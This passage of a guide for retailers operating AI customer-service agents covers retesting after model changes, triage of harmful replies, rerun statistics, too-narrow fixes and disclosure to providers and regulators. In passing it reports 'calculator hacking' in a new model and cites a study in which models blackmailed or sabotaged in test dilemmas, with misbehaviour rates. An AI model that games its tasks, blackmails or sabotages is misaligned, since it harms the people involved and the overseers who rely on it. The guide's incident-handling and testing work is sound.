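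New models bring new faults, such as the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, so the retailer can't rely on its old results when it switches models, though smaller changes need less work.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or an update from the provider | All the tests, the check on the grader, and the staged release |
| New language or tool | The description of the agent, full tests of the new part, and the staged release |
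| Edited system prompt | The odd set, a fresh sample of ordinary messages, and a short first stage |
| New returns policy | Questions about the policy, and a search for old copies |
| New filter or threshold | The filter tests, and messages from people in distress through the whole system |

If several changes will go live together, the tests should cover the combination, because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had looked fine separately. The retailer can ask the provider for a fixed, dated version of the model, so that it doesn't change without warning. Sending the same 300 messages every night costs about £1.50 and could reveal an unannounced change in the length or tone of replies, but it won't detect a rare insult.

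### When a customer reports a harmful reply

Most customers who receive a harmful reply will never report it, so the retailer should make reporting easy. A button beside each reply is best, with a phone number for people who can't use it or no longer trust the chat. The retailer should also accept reports from relatives, its staff and strangers who saw a screenshot, and it shouldn't let the agent judge complaints about itself.

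When a customer presses the report button, the software should save the conversation along with the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieved documents, tool results and filter decisions. A short notice can explain what the software is saving. The customer shouldn't have to describe or prove what happened.

A person then sorts the reports by severity.

| Report | First response by a person | Immediate containment |
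|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm, or a missed crisis | Within minutes, at any hour | Switch to the form and the crisis line |
| Unsafe handling advice | Within minutes, by phone if possible | Send all battery questions to staff |
| Insult | Within an hour | Hold back similar replies for checking |
| Rudeness | By the next working day | None, unless several arrive together |

Staff should help the person affected before they investigate the cause. Someone who has just read that a leaking battery can go in the post needs a correction immediately, even if the engineers are still looking for the log. An insulted customer should get help with the original return and an apology from a named employee, who shouldn't argue about whether the customer was rude first. If a report suggests that somebody is in danger, a suitably trained member of staff should handle it.

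Other customers may have received the same wrong advice without noticing, so staff should search the logs for similar replies and contact the customers who received them. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told users, after withdrawing its flattering model, that the model might have reinforced their negative emotions or urged them to act impulsively. Some of those users may have made serious decisions based on its replies.

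Containment can be crude, because it only has to last until staff find the cause. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was one such measure. But the retailer should save the evidence first, because restoring the old version may remove the settings staff need to reproduce the failure.

### Why "could not reproduce" proves little

An engineer might rerun the conversation 20 times, get 20 polite answers and close the case. If the failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance in that exact context, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent reruns is 1 − 0.999^n.

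| Reruns | Chance of seeing the failure again | Cost at half a penny each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10p |
| 100 | 10% | 50p |
| 1,000 | 63% | £5 |
| 3,000 | 95% | £15 |

If the saved log is intact, it shows that the agent wrote the reply. Reviewers rerun the conversation to estimate how often this would happen again, and change one thing at a time to find the cause.

The customer's report may be correct even if the failure doesn't recur in 3,000 reruns. The failure may be rarer than 1 in 1,000, or the reruns may differ from the original, for example because somebody has since edited a document. "Did not recur in 3,000 reruns with the original settings" is an honest entry for the record, and more useful than "Could not reproduce" because it shows how thoroughly the team checked.

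The same arithmetic applies to the repair. If the failure appeared three times in 3,000 reruns, then 20 clean reruns after the repair are almost no evidence that it worked, because an unchanged agent would pass all 20 about 98% of the time. Even 3,000 clean reruns would happen by luck about 5% of the time if the failure rate were still 1 in 1,000. The reruns also cover only one conversation, which customers are unlikely to repeat exactly.

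### Repairing more than the reported wording

Suppose the agent told a customer to tape over a leaking battery and mail it. The quickest fix is to add a line to the system prompt that forbids this advice. The agent would then respond safely in the reported conversation, but it may still give bad advice about a swollen power bank or a cracked e-cigarette.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how a repair can be too narrow. The fictional dilemmas mentioned earlier might, for example, give a model the chance to blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's research. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the test.

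They then produced new examples in which the model was more likely to explain the values behind its choice, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on about three times as much of this data reduced it to around 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

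Training the model to advise users on their own dilemmas matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader assessment. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as weakness to one particular attack. But it is hard to tell whether a problem is narrow. If it is broad, training on cases like the test can hide it, because the test stops detecting the problem while the model still misbehaves elsewhere.

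The study's percentages don't carry over to a retailer, because the study changed the models' weights and a retailer usually changes only the system prompt. But a retailer can still make the mistake of fixing only the tested cases. For the battery report, staff could write 40 related situations with different products, wordings and languages, use 20 to develop the repair, and hold back the other 20 to check it. If the agent passes the first 20 but fails several of the rest, the repair is too narrow.

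Explaining the reason may help here too. The model should find it easier to apply "Damaged batteries can catch fire in a van, so never suggest posting one" to a cracked e-cigarette than to apply a ban on tape. This is a guess based on the training results, and the retailer can test it for this agent with the 20 reserved situations. The retailer should then rerun the rest of the odd set, because a stronger warning about batteries could make the agent refuse to accept an unopened torch.

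Sometimes the best repair is outside the model. The software could pass every case involving a damaged battery to a member of staff, or show a fixed message that the courier has approved. The retailer has to test any such rule for missed cases, but the retailer no longer depends on the model getting the advice right every time.

### Telling the provider and the authorities

Staff should tell the provider about any serious failure that the underlying model may have contributed to, because other operators use the same model. A useful report includes the model version, the settings, the number of failures and reruns, and the shortest conversation that still causes the problem. Staff should remove personal details before sending it. The provider may have seen similar reports from other companies, or may be able to estimate the failure rate with methods that require the model's weights.

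Providers have started to publish some of their own findings. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases, and came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. An operator should read such reports and consider whether its own agent could do the same.

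Whether the retailer must notify an authority depends on the harm and the country. If the agent reveals one customer's address to another, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires the retailer to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer should list the relevant authorities and deadlines before launch, because 72 hours can pass while staff argue about who should report the leak.

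### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Investigators need detailed logs, but customers type things that they wouldn't want a shop to keep. The widow returning a coat, for example, may have described her husband's illness. The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires, so a possible future use is a poor reason to store every conversation for years.

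The retailer could keep ordinary conversations for 30 days, with access limited to a few trained people, and keep reported ones until the case closes. Some people will complain after 45 days, when their logs are already gone. For these cases, the retailer can keep technical records, such as the model version and the filter's decisions, for longer than the text. A screenshot from the customer may then be enough to rebuild part of the conversation.

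For future tests, staff should replace real names, addresses and stories with invented ones. Because the model may respond differently to the new wording, they should run both versions before deleting the original and check that the failure still occurs at roughly the same rate. If the failure disappears when they change the customer's name, they have learned something about the cause, but they still need another version that triggers the failure for the test set.

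### Reports from outsiders

People other than customers also find failures. A researcher might send the agent hundreds of odd messages and discover that it insults anyone who mixes Welsh and Polish. Software companies have long had a procedure for security flaws found by outsiders. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the details become public later. In 2025 researchers proposed similar arrangements for flaws in AI systems, including flaws unrelated to security.

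The retailer can adopt the basic parts cheaply. It needs a public address for reports, a promise to reply within a few days, and rules on which kinds of testing it permits. Without those rules, a careful researcher may worry about breaking the terms of use and keep quiet, or post the failure on social media instead. The rules should forbid testing with other customers' orders and limit the number of messages.

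Some reports will be trivial or invented, and an open invitation may attract people who mainly want to make the agent swear. Publishing the details of a problem too early can also help attackers, but a company that controls the publication date may delay forever. A fixed period, such as 90 days, prevents this, though the retailer should warn customers sooner if the agent has given them dangerous advice.

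A report of a rare failure needs to include the number of attempts, which a report about ordinary software often doesn't. A screenshot of an insult looks the same whether the rate is one in 20 messages or one in 20,000, so the reporting form should have fields for the number of messages the finder sent and the number of harmful replies.
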